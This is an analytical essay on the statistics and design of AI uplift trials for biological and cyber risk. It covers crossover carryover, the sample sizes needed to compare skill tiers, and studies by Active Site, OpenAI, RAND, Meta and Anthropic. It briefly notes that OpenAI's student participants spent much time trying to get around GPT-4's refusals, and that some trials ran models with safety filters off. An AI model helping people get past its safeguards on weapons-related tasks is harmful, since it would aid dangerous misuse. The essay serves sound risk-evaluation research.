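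The weakness of crossover trials is carryover, the effect of the first condition on results in the second. According to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* (2020), these trials suit stable conditions and treatments that wear off soon after patients stop taking them. Researchers usually leave a gap, called a washout, between the two periods. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* (2026) recommends preventing carryover this way where possible, because correcting for it afterwards requires extra assumptions. But a washout can't remove what participants have learned from a chatbot.

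Suppose people score 30 alone and 50 with AI, a true uplift of 20. If practice raises everyone's score on their second task by 5 points, those who start with AI show an uplift of 15 and those who start alone show 25. The average is still 20, so randomizing the order cancels the practice effect. Now suppose instead that practice has no effect, but people who start with AI learn enough from it to score 38 alone afterwards. Their uplift appears to be 12, while those who start alone still show 20, so the average falls to 16. Carryover can also raise the estimate, if people who have struggled alone ask the chatbot better questions.

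Results from the first task are free of carryover, because nobody has switched conditions yet. A team can analyse them as an ordinary trial to check the crossover estimate, though with 40 people that check will be weak. The tasks have to be different, or people would remember the answers. They should be about equally hard, and the team should rotate which task people do with AI.

A safer way to use people's own earlier performance is to give everyone a task without AI before assignment and adjust for the result. Nobody has used the chatbot yet, so its effects can't carry over into that task. If the earlier and later results correlate at .7, the adjustment removes about half the variance in the later one. The drawback is an extra task, which also gives beginners some practice.

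### Why balance doesn't show who gains more

Stratified randomization makes the arms comparable within each tier, but it doesn't ensure there are enough people to compare the tiers' uplifts. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) derives the sample size that comparison needs. Suppose *N* people are split evenly between two tiers and two arms, and results within each of the four cells have a standard deviation of *σ*.

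- The overall uplift is the difference between two averages of *N*/2 people each. Its variance is 2*σ*²/(*N*/2), or 4*σ*²/*N*, so its standard error is 2*σ*/√*N*.
- The gap between the tiers' uplifts combines four averages of *N*/4 people each. Its variance is 4*σ*²/(*N*/4), or 16*σ*²/*N*, so its standard error is 4*σ*/√*N*.

The gap therefore has twice the standard error. The number of extra people the team needs depends on the size of the gap. The table assumes an overall uplift of 20 points, from 20% to 40%. A trial needs about 160 people to detect that uplift with 80% power.

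| Uplift of novices | Uplift of experts | Gap | People needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 0 points | 40 points | about 160 |
| 30 points | 10 points | 20 points | about 640 |
| 25 points | 15 points | 10 points | about 2,600 |

Detecting a gap in uplift between skill groups takes four times the sample needed to detect the overall uplift if the gap is as large as that uplift, and sixteen times if it is half as large. Gelman takes half as a reasonable default when a treatment helps everyone to some extent. If the team recruits only the 160 people needed to detect the overall uplift, it has about a 10% chance of detecting a gap half that size. When it does detect one, its estimate of the gap will on average be more than three times too large.

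Splitting each tier evenly between treatment and control adds little precision. If chance split 30 experts into 18 and 12 instead of 15 and 15, the variance of their estimated uplift would rise by only about 4%. The number of people in each tier matters much more. To detect a difference in uplift between tiers, a trial in which 10% of participants are experts needs about 2.8 times as many people as one with tiers of equal size.

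The blog Data Colada considers researchers who have run a study in one group and want to show that the effect is smaller in another. If the first study had 100 people and the effect is 70% smaller in the second group, the new study needs 800 people. The blog suggests that many smaller studies appear to find such a difference because researchers often get a significant effect in one group but not the other, and conclude that the groups differ. But an uplift of 20 points that is just significant is nearly the same result as an uplift of 15 points that just misses significance.

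### A proposal for measuring expert uplift

A proposal that circulated online in 2026, in response to Active Site's trial, combines stratification with self-comparison. Its rationale is that experts gain from AI before novices do, so trials should measure them first, but that experts differ too much to share a baseline. For example, a postdoc with three years of cell culture and a professor with twenty years of virology are both experts. Trials would therefore group experts by degree and years of professional experience. Each expert would complete one task with the internet and a matched task with AI, with half starting with the internet and half with AI. One hypothetical result in the proposal is that AI cuts the time postdocs with two to five years' experience need for a cloning task by 40%.

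Comparing each expert with themselves solves part of the problem, because the professor's higher starting level no longer affects the estimate. But the professor may also gain less from AI than the postdoc does, so the average uplift still depends on which experts the team recruits. The proposal also treats novices as roughly interchangeable, which is doubtful because the entry rules put a philosophy graduate and a third-year biology student in the same tier. Novice trials could therefore benefit from a baseline task too.

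When every participant works both with and without AI, the team doesn't need strata to balance skill between the arms, and their main use is to report results for each skill group. Showing that groups differ takes many more participants than detecting an effect in one group. If the ratio between an expert's two completion times typically varies by a factor of two for reasons unrelated to AI, a trial would need roughly 15 to 20 postdocs to detect a 40% time saving. It would need about 190 experts, half postdocs and half professors, to show that postdocs save 40% and professors only 20%. Degree and years of experience may also be poor ways to form the groups, since Esvelt's biologists all had graduate training but lacked the knowledge their problem required.

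Carryover is the main risk, and it depends on the task. Experts already know the general techniques, so they may learn less from a chatbot that they can use later. But if an expert lacks only one fact, a single answer could help with every similar task afterwards. The design should work best for short tasks that draw on different facts, and worst for weeks of bench work, where the second procedure repeats much of the first. A team that can find only 20 experts would do better to recruit them all from one narrow group than to spread them across several strata too small to give useful results.

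## A trial that measured differences among novices: Active Site, 2025

Active Site, a US research non-profit, is one of the few teams to have measured how much its novices differed from one another. It scored its 153 participants on laboratory experience and tested whether the scores predicted how well they did or how much AI helped them. The trial ran from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Participants worked alone for 39 sessions of four hours each.

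The participants had five tasks: pipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately), cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Cell culture, cloning and virus production are the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the trial's main measure was whether a participant passed all three. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They got a goal for each one, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of available materials, some of which were irrelevant.

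The 77 people in the AI arm could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The 76 in the control arm had internet access with AI tools blocked. Before the assignment, everyone took a four-hour course in using language models, which probably reduced differences in AI skill.

### Who got in

Applicants could join if they had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in mammalian cell culture, molecular cloning or qPCR, the technique behind the RNA task. Because the limit covered only hands-on experience in those techniques, someone who had spent a summer pipetting in a soil chemistry laboratory could enrol, and so could a biology student with three years of lectures. It's unclear whether the two-week limit applied to each technique or to all three together.

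The team advertised around Boston, at universities, on social media and at community events. It paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. Hong and colleagues describe 81% of the participants as undergraduates. That figure matches the 124 people whose highest qualification was below a bachelor's degree, although 22 of them listed only a high school diploma. Another 15 people had a bachelor's degree and seven had a master's. By chance, 15 of these graduates were assigned to the AI arm and seven to the control arm.

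The paper gives two inconsistent accounts of what the participants studied. According to the main text, half came from biological sciences, 32% from other STEM subjects and 18%, or about 28 of the 153, from the humanities or other fields. According to the table of educational backgrounds, 134 people (88%) studied STEM, nine did not, one was interdisciplinary and nine gave no answer, which leaves at most 19 outside STEM. Perhaps the team classified borderline subjects such as psychology in two different ways. The table also doesn't separate biologists from other scientists, so it can't confirm that half the sample studied biology.

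By either account, most of these novices had a scientific background. They fit the AI companies' descriptions of people with basic technical training fairly well, and the trial provides little evidence about people without such training.

The experience score has five parts, one for each task, each running from 0 to 6.

| Part of the score | Control arm, average | AI arm, average |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 2.3 | 2.6 |
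| Cell culture | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Virus production | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| RNA measurement | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| **Total out of 30** | 4.4 | 5.0 |

Pipetting accounts for about half of the average total, which makes sense because the entry rule limited experience in the other techniques but not in pipetting. A participant's total therefore depended heavily on how much they had used a pipette. On average, participants had almost no experience of cell culture, cloning or making viruses.

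However, up to about 24 participants scored above 10, since Hong and colleagues report that 84% scored 10 or less. Someone with 11 points must have earned at least five of them outside pipetting, in techniques that the entry rule was meant to restrict.

### What the novices managed

Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) passed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%). The 95% confidence intervals are about −10 to 7 percentage points for the risk difference and 0.24 to 2.62 for the risk ratio. AI access could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Active Site notes in its summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could swing this result.

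The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 69% passed with AI and 55% without. That difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They built this model after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

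The control arm's 55% success rate on cell culture is as informative about baseline expertise as any comparison between arms. Biologists usually learn cell culture in person, because it depends on keeping everything sterile and on seeing that cells look unhealthy. Yet over half of a group that averaged 0.5 out of 6 for cell culture experience learned it from the internet in eight weeks. Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

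The control arm's success rate was 78% for pipetting, 55% for cell culture, 18% for cloning, 12% for virus production and 7% for RNA measurement. Time explains part of this variation, since the team released the RNA task only at session 23. But the same people, all labeled "novices", were competent beginners at one task and rarely succeeded at another.

### How a wrong guess about novices cost the trial its power

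To decide how many people to recruit, the team used pilot simulations to estimate how many novices would complete the core tasks. The estimates were 18.8% for the control arm and 40.4% for the AI arm. At those rates, 75 people per arm would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

| Task | Control arm, expected | Control arm, actual | AI arm, expected | AI arm, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
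| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

In the control arm, the guess for cell culture was almost exactly right, but the guesses for cloning and virus production were more than three times the observed rates. Hong and colleagues write that success in cell culture was much higher than anticipated, which is hard to reconcile with their planning figure of 53%.

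Low success rates reduce power because the same relative improvement adds fewer successes. Doubling a rate of 18.8% adds about 19 successes per 100 people, which a trial of 150 people would probably detect. Doubling a rate of 6.6% adds fewer than seven, and detecting that increase with the same test and 90% power would have required about 350 people per arm. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (here, a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%).

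Other people made the same mistake. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before anyone knew it.

| Who made the forecast | Control arm, median forecast | AI arm, median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
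| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate predictions. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy, but an expert might plausibly forget how hard a routine procedure was the first time. A team that relies on experts to predict its control arm's success rate may run a trial that is far too small.

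Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies, or longer trials to give novices more time to finish. Future teams can also use this trial's figures for planning. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group that helped run the trial, considers these figures one of the trial's main benefits, because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do. If a later trial finds an uplift of, say, 15 percentage points, people will have a baseline to judge it against.

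A trial with several hundred people per arm would still be a big undertaking. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and METR thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money.

### The same people kept succeeding

The results suggest that these novices may have differed in some lasting way. Participants had to pass cell culture before they could try virus production, so anyone who passed both cloning and virus production had completed the core tasks. In the control arm, 14 people passed cloning and nine passed virus production. If success on the two tasks were unrelated, we would expect one or two people to pass both, but five did. In the AI arm, 12 people passed cloning and 14 passed virus production, so we would expect about two to pass both, but four did. Across both arms, nine people completed the core tasks, compared with about four expected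 by chance.

Part of the surplus comes from the 25 people who quit or missed too many sessions, since they passed very little. But among the 128 who attended nearly every session, nine finished, more than the four or five expected by chance.

Hong and colleagues' comparison of statistical models supports this. Models that gave each participant an individual level of ability predicted held-back results much better than models that treated everyone in the same arm alike (a score of −309 compared with −363, where closer to zero is better).

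Ability here could include manual skill, persistence, general intelligence or free time in the evening to think about the tasks. Neither calculation can separate these factors, but measures taken from each participant might.

### What the subgroup tests found

Hong and colleagues tested whether several characteristics predicted success or changed the effect of AI. They ran the tests only on cell culture, which 95 people passed. The 26 successes in cloning, 23 in virus production and 13 in RNA measurement were too few to split further. They left out pipetting, although 122 people passed it and participants' experience varied most in that technique.

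| Characteristic | Odds ratio for passing | Factor by which AI's odds ratio changes |
|---|---|---|
| Biology experience score | 1.02 (0.72 to 1.43) | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) |
| Experience with language models | 1.05 (0.75 to 1.48) | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) |
| Non-verbal reasoning | 1.91 (1.24 to 2.94) | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) |

Each figure is for a difference of one standard deviation, about 4.7 points on the experience score and 12.5 points on the reasoning test. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and a value of 1 means no difference.

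#### Biology experience

With an odds ratio of 1.02, if one person had a 50% chance of passing cell culture, a similar person with 4.7 more points of experience would have a 50.5% chance. Given the confidence interval, the second person's chance could be anywhere between about 42% and 59%, so a large benefit from experience is unlikely in this group, but a moderate one is possible.

The second column shows how uplift varied with experience. Across all participants, AI multiplied the odds of passing cell culture by about 1.8. The factor of 0.68 means that this multiplier was about a third smaller for each extra 4.7 points of experience. Based on the success rates and the odds ratios within each arm, someone who scored 0 would pass roughly 51% of the time without AI and 73% with it. Someone who scored 9 would pass roughly 60% of the time without AI and 64% with it.

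Taken at face value, the estimate of 0.68 implies that AI gave the least experienced people about five times as much uplift as those with a score of 9. But its interval (0.34 to 1.36) is so wide that the data barely support this pattern over others. At the low end, AI multiplies the odds of passing by about 5 for someone with a score of 0 and makes someone with a score of 9 less likely to pass. At the high end, AI multiplies the odds by only about 1.3 for someone with a score of 0, compared with about 2.4 for someone with a score of 9.

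Hong and colleagues found no subgroup with a substantially different effect, but this is weak evidence that none exists. The width of the interval suggests that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the true factor was below about 0.37 or above about 2.7. The sample sizes for comparing tiers also suggest that 153 people are too few to reliably detect smaller changes.

In this trial, the estimates lean towards larger gains for people with less biology experience and for people with less experience with language models, though both results could easily be chance. Chan and colleagues expected the opposite, that people with basic training would gain more than complete beginners. Hong and colleagues lean towards the same view in their discussion, where they suggest that novices may fail to recognise a model's mistakes.

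The experience score may have failed to predict success for several reasons. The entry rule had left a group with a narrow range of experience, like the second-year programming students whom Feigenspan and colleagues tested. Half of the score came from pipetting, which most participants mastered within days. And over eight weeks, a more careful participant could easily overtake one with a small head start. The result doesn't show that experience is unimportant in general, since a virologist would presumably have passed cell culture in the minimum time.

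#### Reasoning ability

The reasoning test, a set of visual pattern puzzles called Raven's matrices, did predict success. For someone with a 50% chance of passing cell culture, a score 12.5 points higher corresponds to a chance of about 66% (interval 55% to 75%). The result (p = 0.003) would remain significant after a strict correction to account for the six characteristics the team tested.

Reasoning ability helped about equally in both arms, with odds ratios of 1.95 without AI and 1.84 with it. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.94, but the interval from 0.39 to 2.27 again allows large differences in either direction. AI's effect on the odds might have been more than twice as large for people one standard deviation higher in reasoning ability, or less than half as large.

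The participants averaged about 115 on the test, where the general population averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so the typical participant outscored roughly five people in six. Among control-arm participants who attended nearly every session, 63% passed cell culture. If the odds ratio holds at lower scores, someone who scored 100 would have passed only about 43% of the time. Although this is an extrapolation, it is a reason not to treat the control arm's results as typical of people without laboratory training.

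Reasoning ability was the only characteristic that predicted success in this trial, and none of the entry rules described so far include it. Two trials with the same entry rule could have very different control arms if only one of them recruits at Boston universities.

#### Skill with AI

Participants in the AI arm used anywhere from almost no tokens (the short chunks of text that models process) to 1.4 million. Heavier use did not clearly predict passing cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73), and neither did the number of images a participant uploaded.

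METR argues that trials like this measure a model's ability together with participants' skill at using it, and may therefore understate how much the model could help people who learn to use it well. For example, it notes that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image to the models, though doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. The true share may be lower, because the team could not count images uploaded to Claude.

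### When the team measured skill

The trial's diagram places the baseline surveys at session 5, after assignment to arms and four sessions of laboratory work. The surveys cover things participants were learning about that week, including pipetting, which makes up half of the experience score. The AI arm had passed the pipetting task sooner, after a median of about two days compared with three. A participant who had just mastered the pipette might rate their previous experience differently from one who was still struggling with it.

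The trial is even more likely to have influenced answers about experience with language models, because by then one arm had spent a week using them for hours a day. Opinions of AI also changed during the trial. Between week 2 and week 8, people in the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people in the AI arm became less convinced that it had.

There is no sign that this distorted the experience score much. The arms averaged 4.4 and 5.0, a difference of about a ninth of a standard deviation, which is well within what chance would produce. But similar averages don't rule out errors that differ by arm. Surveying participants on the day they signed up would have removed this doubt with almost no extra effort.

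The reasoning test came at the end of the study, and 127 people took it. Eight weeks with a chatbot are unlikely to change how well someone solves visual puzzles, so the timing matters less here than it does for a survey about experience. But people who had done well in the study might have tried harder on the test, which would exaggerate the link between reasoning and success. Another 26 people didn't take the test, about as many as the 25 who quit or missed too many sessions, so the result mostly describes people who stayed to the end. The two arms lost similar numbers, though, with 12 people from the control arm and 13 from the AI arm.

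The assignment did not take skill into account. The independent statistician who ran it stratified participants by whether they preferred morning or afternoon sessions, so that there would be enough workstations. With 153 people, stratifying by skill would have improved the trial's precision by less than 1%. Collecting a reasoning score from every participant beforehand and including it in the analysis of cell culture would have helped more. By a rough calculation, it would have removed about 9% of the variance, equivalent to recruiting about 15 more people.

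### Wrong advice from the models

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined for SecureBio and RAND whether poor manual skill explained the novices' low success rate in cloning. They reviewed the AI arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Before doing any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and the right method for joining them. This step is purely intellectual, so a chatbot should be able to help with it.

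In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI arm requested materials and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 passed, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the bench work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct. Rodriguez and colleagues instead recorded what each person used in their last attempt. They found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces and another four had used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 succeeded. That is a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% (12 of the 56) in the original analysis.

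The researchers acknowledge that the 41% is an upper estimate, because nobody knows whether the other 31 would have failed at the bench anyway. The people who arrived at a workable plan were probably more able than the rest. The sample is also small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 59%. Mak had earlier co-written SecureBio's article arguing that the tacit-knowledge barrier is a myth, so the team might have hoped for this finding, but the notebook counts don't depend on anyone's opinion.

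Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the trial's low uplift to mistakes by the mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. The AI arm first requested materials sooner than the control arm, but it was no quicker to request the right ones.

Wrong advice from the model can't fully explain why cloning was so hard, because the control arm had no model and only 14 of its 76 members passed. It better explains why the AI arm didn't outperform the control arm. If all 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials had received correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the arm's 77 members would have passed. That is 32%, compared with 18% in the control arm.

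Whether a repeat would find this depends on how much the models have improved. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected a repeat in 2026 to find a median success rate of 7% in the AI arm across the core tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues are more optimistic, because they found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and coped much better with badly written questions. If they are right, skill at using AI should matter less in a future trial.

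Newer models still make mistakes when they have to plan a whole experiment. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), an October test of cloning design, the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and left 14 of 50 planning tasks unsolved after ten attempts. Most of the failures were errors that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely catch, and few came from missing basic knowledge. People with cloning experience might therefore gain more from such a model than people without it. Active Site's trial couldn't test this possibility because its participants averaged 0.6 out of 6 for cloning experience and more than half of the control arm scored zero.

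## Trials that recruited more than one tier

A trial that enrols both novices and experts can compare how much each tier gains from AI. Active Site's trial enrolled only beginners, so it could not make this comparison. OpenAI, RAND and Meta each ran a trial with several kinds of participant in 2024, and Anthropic has since moved from testing novices to testing people with doctorates. In any of these trials, the same data can give opposite answers about which tier gained more, depending on how gain is defined.

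### Who gains more depends on the scale

If AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 10% and experts' from 40% to 55%, novices gain more by risk ratio (2.0 against 1.4) and experts gain more by risk difference (15 points against 5), as with the sixty volunteers. Other scales also disagree. Novices gain more by odds ratio (2.1 against 1.8), but AI cuts experts' failures by a quarter, from 60% to 45%, and novices' by only about a twentieth.

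Whether to use the risk difference or the risk ratio depends on the question. Multiplying each tier's risk difference by the number of people in that tier gives the number of additional people who could do the task. If AI raised the success rate by 5 percentage points among 100,000 novices and by 15 points among 1,000 experts, it would add 5,000 successful novices and 150 successful experts. The risk ratio measures how much AI changes one person's chance of success relative to their chance without it.

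The two tiers in this example may even have received the same help. Suppose the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, experts' attempts are better on average, and an attempt succeeds if its quality exceeds a fixed threshold. If AI improves every attempt by 0.37 standard deviations, success rates change as follows.

| Success rate without AI | With AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
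| 0.1% | 0.33% | 0.2 points | 3.3 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2.0 |
| 40% | 55% | 15 points | 1.4 |
| 87% | 93% | 6 points | 1.07 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 points | 1.01 |

The risk difference is largest on tasks of moderate difficulty and almost disappears on very hard or very easy ones. A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails with or without AI, and a ceiling effect occurs when it is so easy that nearly everyone succeeds either way. In both cases, a trial can miss help that would have been obvious on a different task.

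Task difficulty can also change which tier gains more from AI. In the table, novices succeed 5% of the time without AI and experts 40%, and experts gain more percentage points. If the team made the task easy enough for the same novices to succeed 40% of the time without AI, the same experts would succeed 87% of the time. With the same AI, novices would then gain 15 points and experts 6.

Laboratory trials have come close to both ceiling and floor effects. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, so the pilot had little chance of detecting any. Active Site's trial had the opposite problem, since fewer than 7% of its control arm completed the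 core tasks.

### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reported a trial of 50 experienced biologists with doctorates and 50 "student-level" participants who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each tier, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then the company's leading model.

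Participants spent about three hours on five written research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. Biosecurity specialists wrote the scoring guide. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps) and for completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out).

| Gain from GPT-4, in points | Experts | Students |
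|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it ran. GPT-4 made no clear difference to how long people took or how hard they found the tasks.

Experts appear to have gained more than three times as much accuracy as students, but OpenAI gave the two tiers different versions of GPT-4. Experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while students used the standard version, which often refused. By an automated count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. Students spent much of their time trying to get around the refusals. The gap between the tiers therefore combines the effects of skill and safeguards, which the data cannot separate.

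The tiers also differed in their experience with language models, which could have helped the students. About half of the students used the models every day, but very few of the experts did. OpenAI found no link between this experience and accuracy, though the groups were too small to rule one out. The students, whose median age was 25, were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, so the company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two tiers.

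Even without these problems, the gap of 0.63 points in accuracy would be weak evidence. If participants' average scores within each arm had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, then with 25 people in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −0.5 to 1.8 points, which includes the possibility that students gained more.

The scoring rules may have made it harder for students to show improvement. Anyone who missed an early step got no credit for the later, more advanced steps in that part of the task, because a real attempt would have failed at that point. This makes sense as a measure of danger, but a student who missed the first step and got GPT-4's help with four later ones would have scored no higher than one who had learned nothing. Experts are less likely to miss the first step, so the same help would have raised their scores more.

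Innovation scores in OpenAI's trial were low in every group, perhaps because participants could answer with well-known methods. OpenAI also counted how many participants reached certain score thresholds, but on most tasks too few reached 9 or 10 for those counts to be useful. More experts reached thresholds of 7 and 8 with GPT-4, but the increases were not significant.

In two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it. Like the Scale AI and SecureBio comparison of novices with virologists, this comparison measures whether AI can close the performance gap between tiers. It doesn't measure which tier gains more, since experts with GPT-4 again outperformed students with it.

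### Mixed teams at RAND

In RAND's trial, also from January 2024, twelve teams of three people with mixed backgrounds spent up to seven weeks planning a fictional biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and the others also had one of two language models. Expert graders found no significant difference between the plans. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one of the models scored slightly lower and teams with the other scored slightly higher.

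RAND added three teams to see how background affected the results. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology and little practice with language models. The third was skilled with language models but had no background in biology or operations. That team did comparatively well, and RAND's researchers concluded that a team's membership affected its score more than access to a language model did.

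This is useful evidence that baseline expertise matters, but it doesn't show who gains from AI. All three added teams had a language model, so it is unknown how similar people would have done without one. The finding about AI skill also rests on a single team, whose three members may have been unusually able or hard-working.

Teams are also harder to assign to a tier, because a team's expertise is not the average of its members'. One microbiologist may be enough to catch an error that two colleagues would miss. A team with a biologist, a planner and a skilled AI user might gain less from a chatbot than a team of three people with similar skills, because its members can already fill each other's gaps. A trial with 12 teams of three has an effective sample size closer to 12 than to 36.

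OpenAI suggested several reasons why its trial found a mild uplift and RAND's did not, including that OpenAI's trial used an unguarded model, a larger sample, different scoring and shorter sessions. OpenAI's trial also tested individuals.

### Meta's security professionals and novices

In 2024, Meta tested whether its Llama 3 405B model helped people hack computer systems, as part of a set of security tests called CyberSecEval 3. The 62 volunteers were Meta employees, half with experience attacking systems and half without. Everyone first attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and the model.

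Novices completed about 22% more phases of the attack with the model than without it, and experts completed about 6% fewer. Neither change was statistically significant.

All participants worked without AI first, so Meta's comparison also includes the effects of practice, tiredness and any difference between the two challenges. These effects would cancel out in a comparison of novices with experts only if they were the same for both tiers. A first hacking challenge probably teaches a beginner more than a professional, so some of the novices' improvement may come from practice. A crossover trial with a randomized order would have cancelled out the practice effect.

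Percentage changes in phases completed have the same problem as risk ratios. If novices went from 2.0 phases to 2.44 and experts from 6.0 to 5.64, the changes would be +22% and −6%, but each would be less than half a phase.

The novices also worked for a large technology company, so Meta's results say little about people without a technical background.

### Anthropic's move from novices to doctoral biologists

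Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with each major release. Several of these cards describe trials with an internet-only control arm, and the participants in these trials changed between 2025 and 2026.

| Model tested | Participants | Written task | AI arm; control arm | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | "Novices" | Plan for acquiring a weapon | 8–10; 8–10 | 63% against 25%, or 2.53 times |
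| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | PhD-level biologists | Protocol for reconstructing a virus | 10; 11 | 1.97 times the control arm's score |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | PhD molecular biologists | Report on new biological workflows | 20 in total | About 2 times the control arm's score |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | PhD-level biologists | Protocol for reconstructing a virus | 12; 6 | 4.3 critical failures out of 18 |
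| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | PhD chemists | Scenario with a new chemical agent | 7; 3 | Moderate uplift |

#### The novice trial

For its Opus 4 trial, Anthropic hired participants through two outside firms and gave them up to two days. The system card calls them novices but doesn't state the entry criteria or their biology background. For a different test, the card defines novices as people with STEM degrees, intermediates as people with degrees in the relevant field, and experts as people with doctorates in that field. It is unclear whether the trial used the same definition of novice.

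The average score was 63% ± 13% with Opus 4 and 25% ± 13% without it. The trial's description doesn't define "±". If each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the 38-point gain runs from about 25 to 51 points if the ±13% figures are standard deviations, and from about −1 to 77 points if they are standard errors.

This trial also shows how a ceiling on scores can limit the uplift ratio. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 5 times or more would mean significant additional risk. But the control arm averaged 25%, so even a perfect score in the AI arm would have been only 4 times as high. No model could have reached the threshold unless the control arm had averaged 20% or less, so a small difference in the novices' skill could put it out of reach.

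Every participant's plan in the trial contained at least one critical failure. If Anthropic had counted only plans without such failures, both arms would have scored zero and the trial would have shown no uplift.

In 2024, Anthropic gave a knowledge test of 33 questions to the three groups of people, and it later gave the same questions to its models. It treated a model that matched experts on at least 27 questions as a stand-in for a novice with AI help. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17. Using a model this way assumes that a novice would pass on its answers unchanged, but the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial scored well below the models working alone.

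#### The trials of people with doctorates

In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic reported a trial in which PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus that is hard to make. The company compared three models, each against its own control arm.

| Model | Average score with AI | Reported uplift | Implied control arm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 times | 0.31 |
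| Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 times | 0.27 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 times | 0.34 |

Anthropic had said in advance that an uplift of more than 2 times would be an important warning sign, and Opus 4.5 fell just short of that threshold. Participants in its trial had four days, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial, and the control arm also scored higher. Against the Opus 4 control arm, the same score of 0.668 would have been an uplift of 2.4 times, above the threshold. Anthropic was right to compare each model with a control arm that had the same amount of time. But with about ten people per arm, a few stronger biologists in either arm would have been enough to change whether the uplift exceeded the threshold.

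In its February 2026 card, Anthropic gave the Opus 4.5 group's average as 0.61, instead of the 0.668 in the older card, without explaining the change. If the control arm's score stayed the same, the uplift would be 1.8 times. Anthropic also changed the warning sign for critical failures from an average below 4.5 to one below 1.8, so an average between the two would be a warning sign only under the older card.

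By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting the number of people in each arm. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Both groups were PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise, and both had 16 hours over three days. This is the fairest comparison across cards, but the Opus 4.6 average matches the one in the February card, so Anthropic probably reused that group. If so, Anthropic did not randomly assign participants to the two models, and the biologists recruited in one season may have been more skilled than those recruited in another.

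#### Why the novice and expert results don't compare

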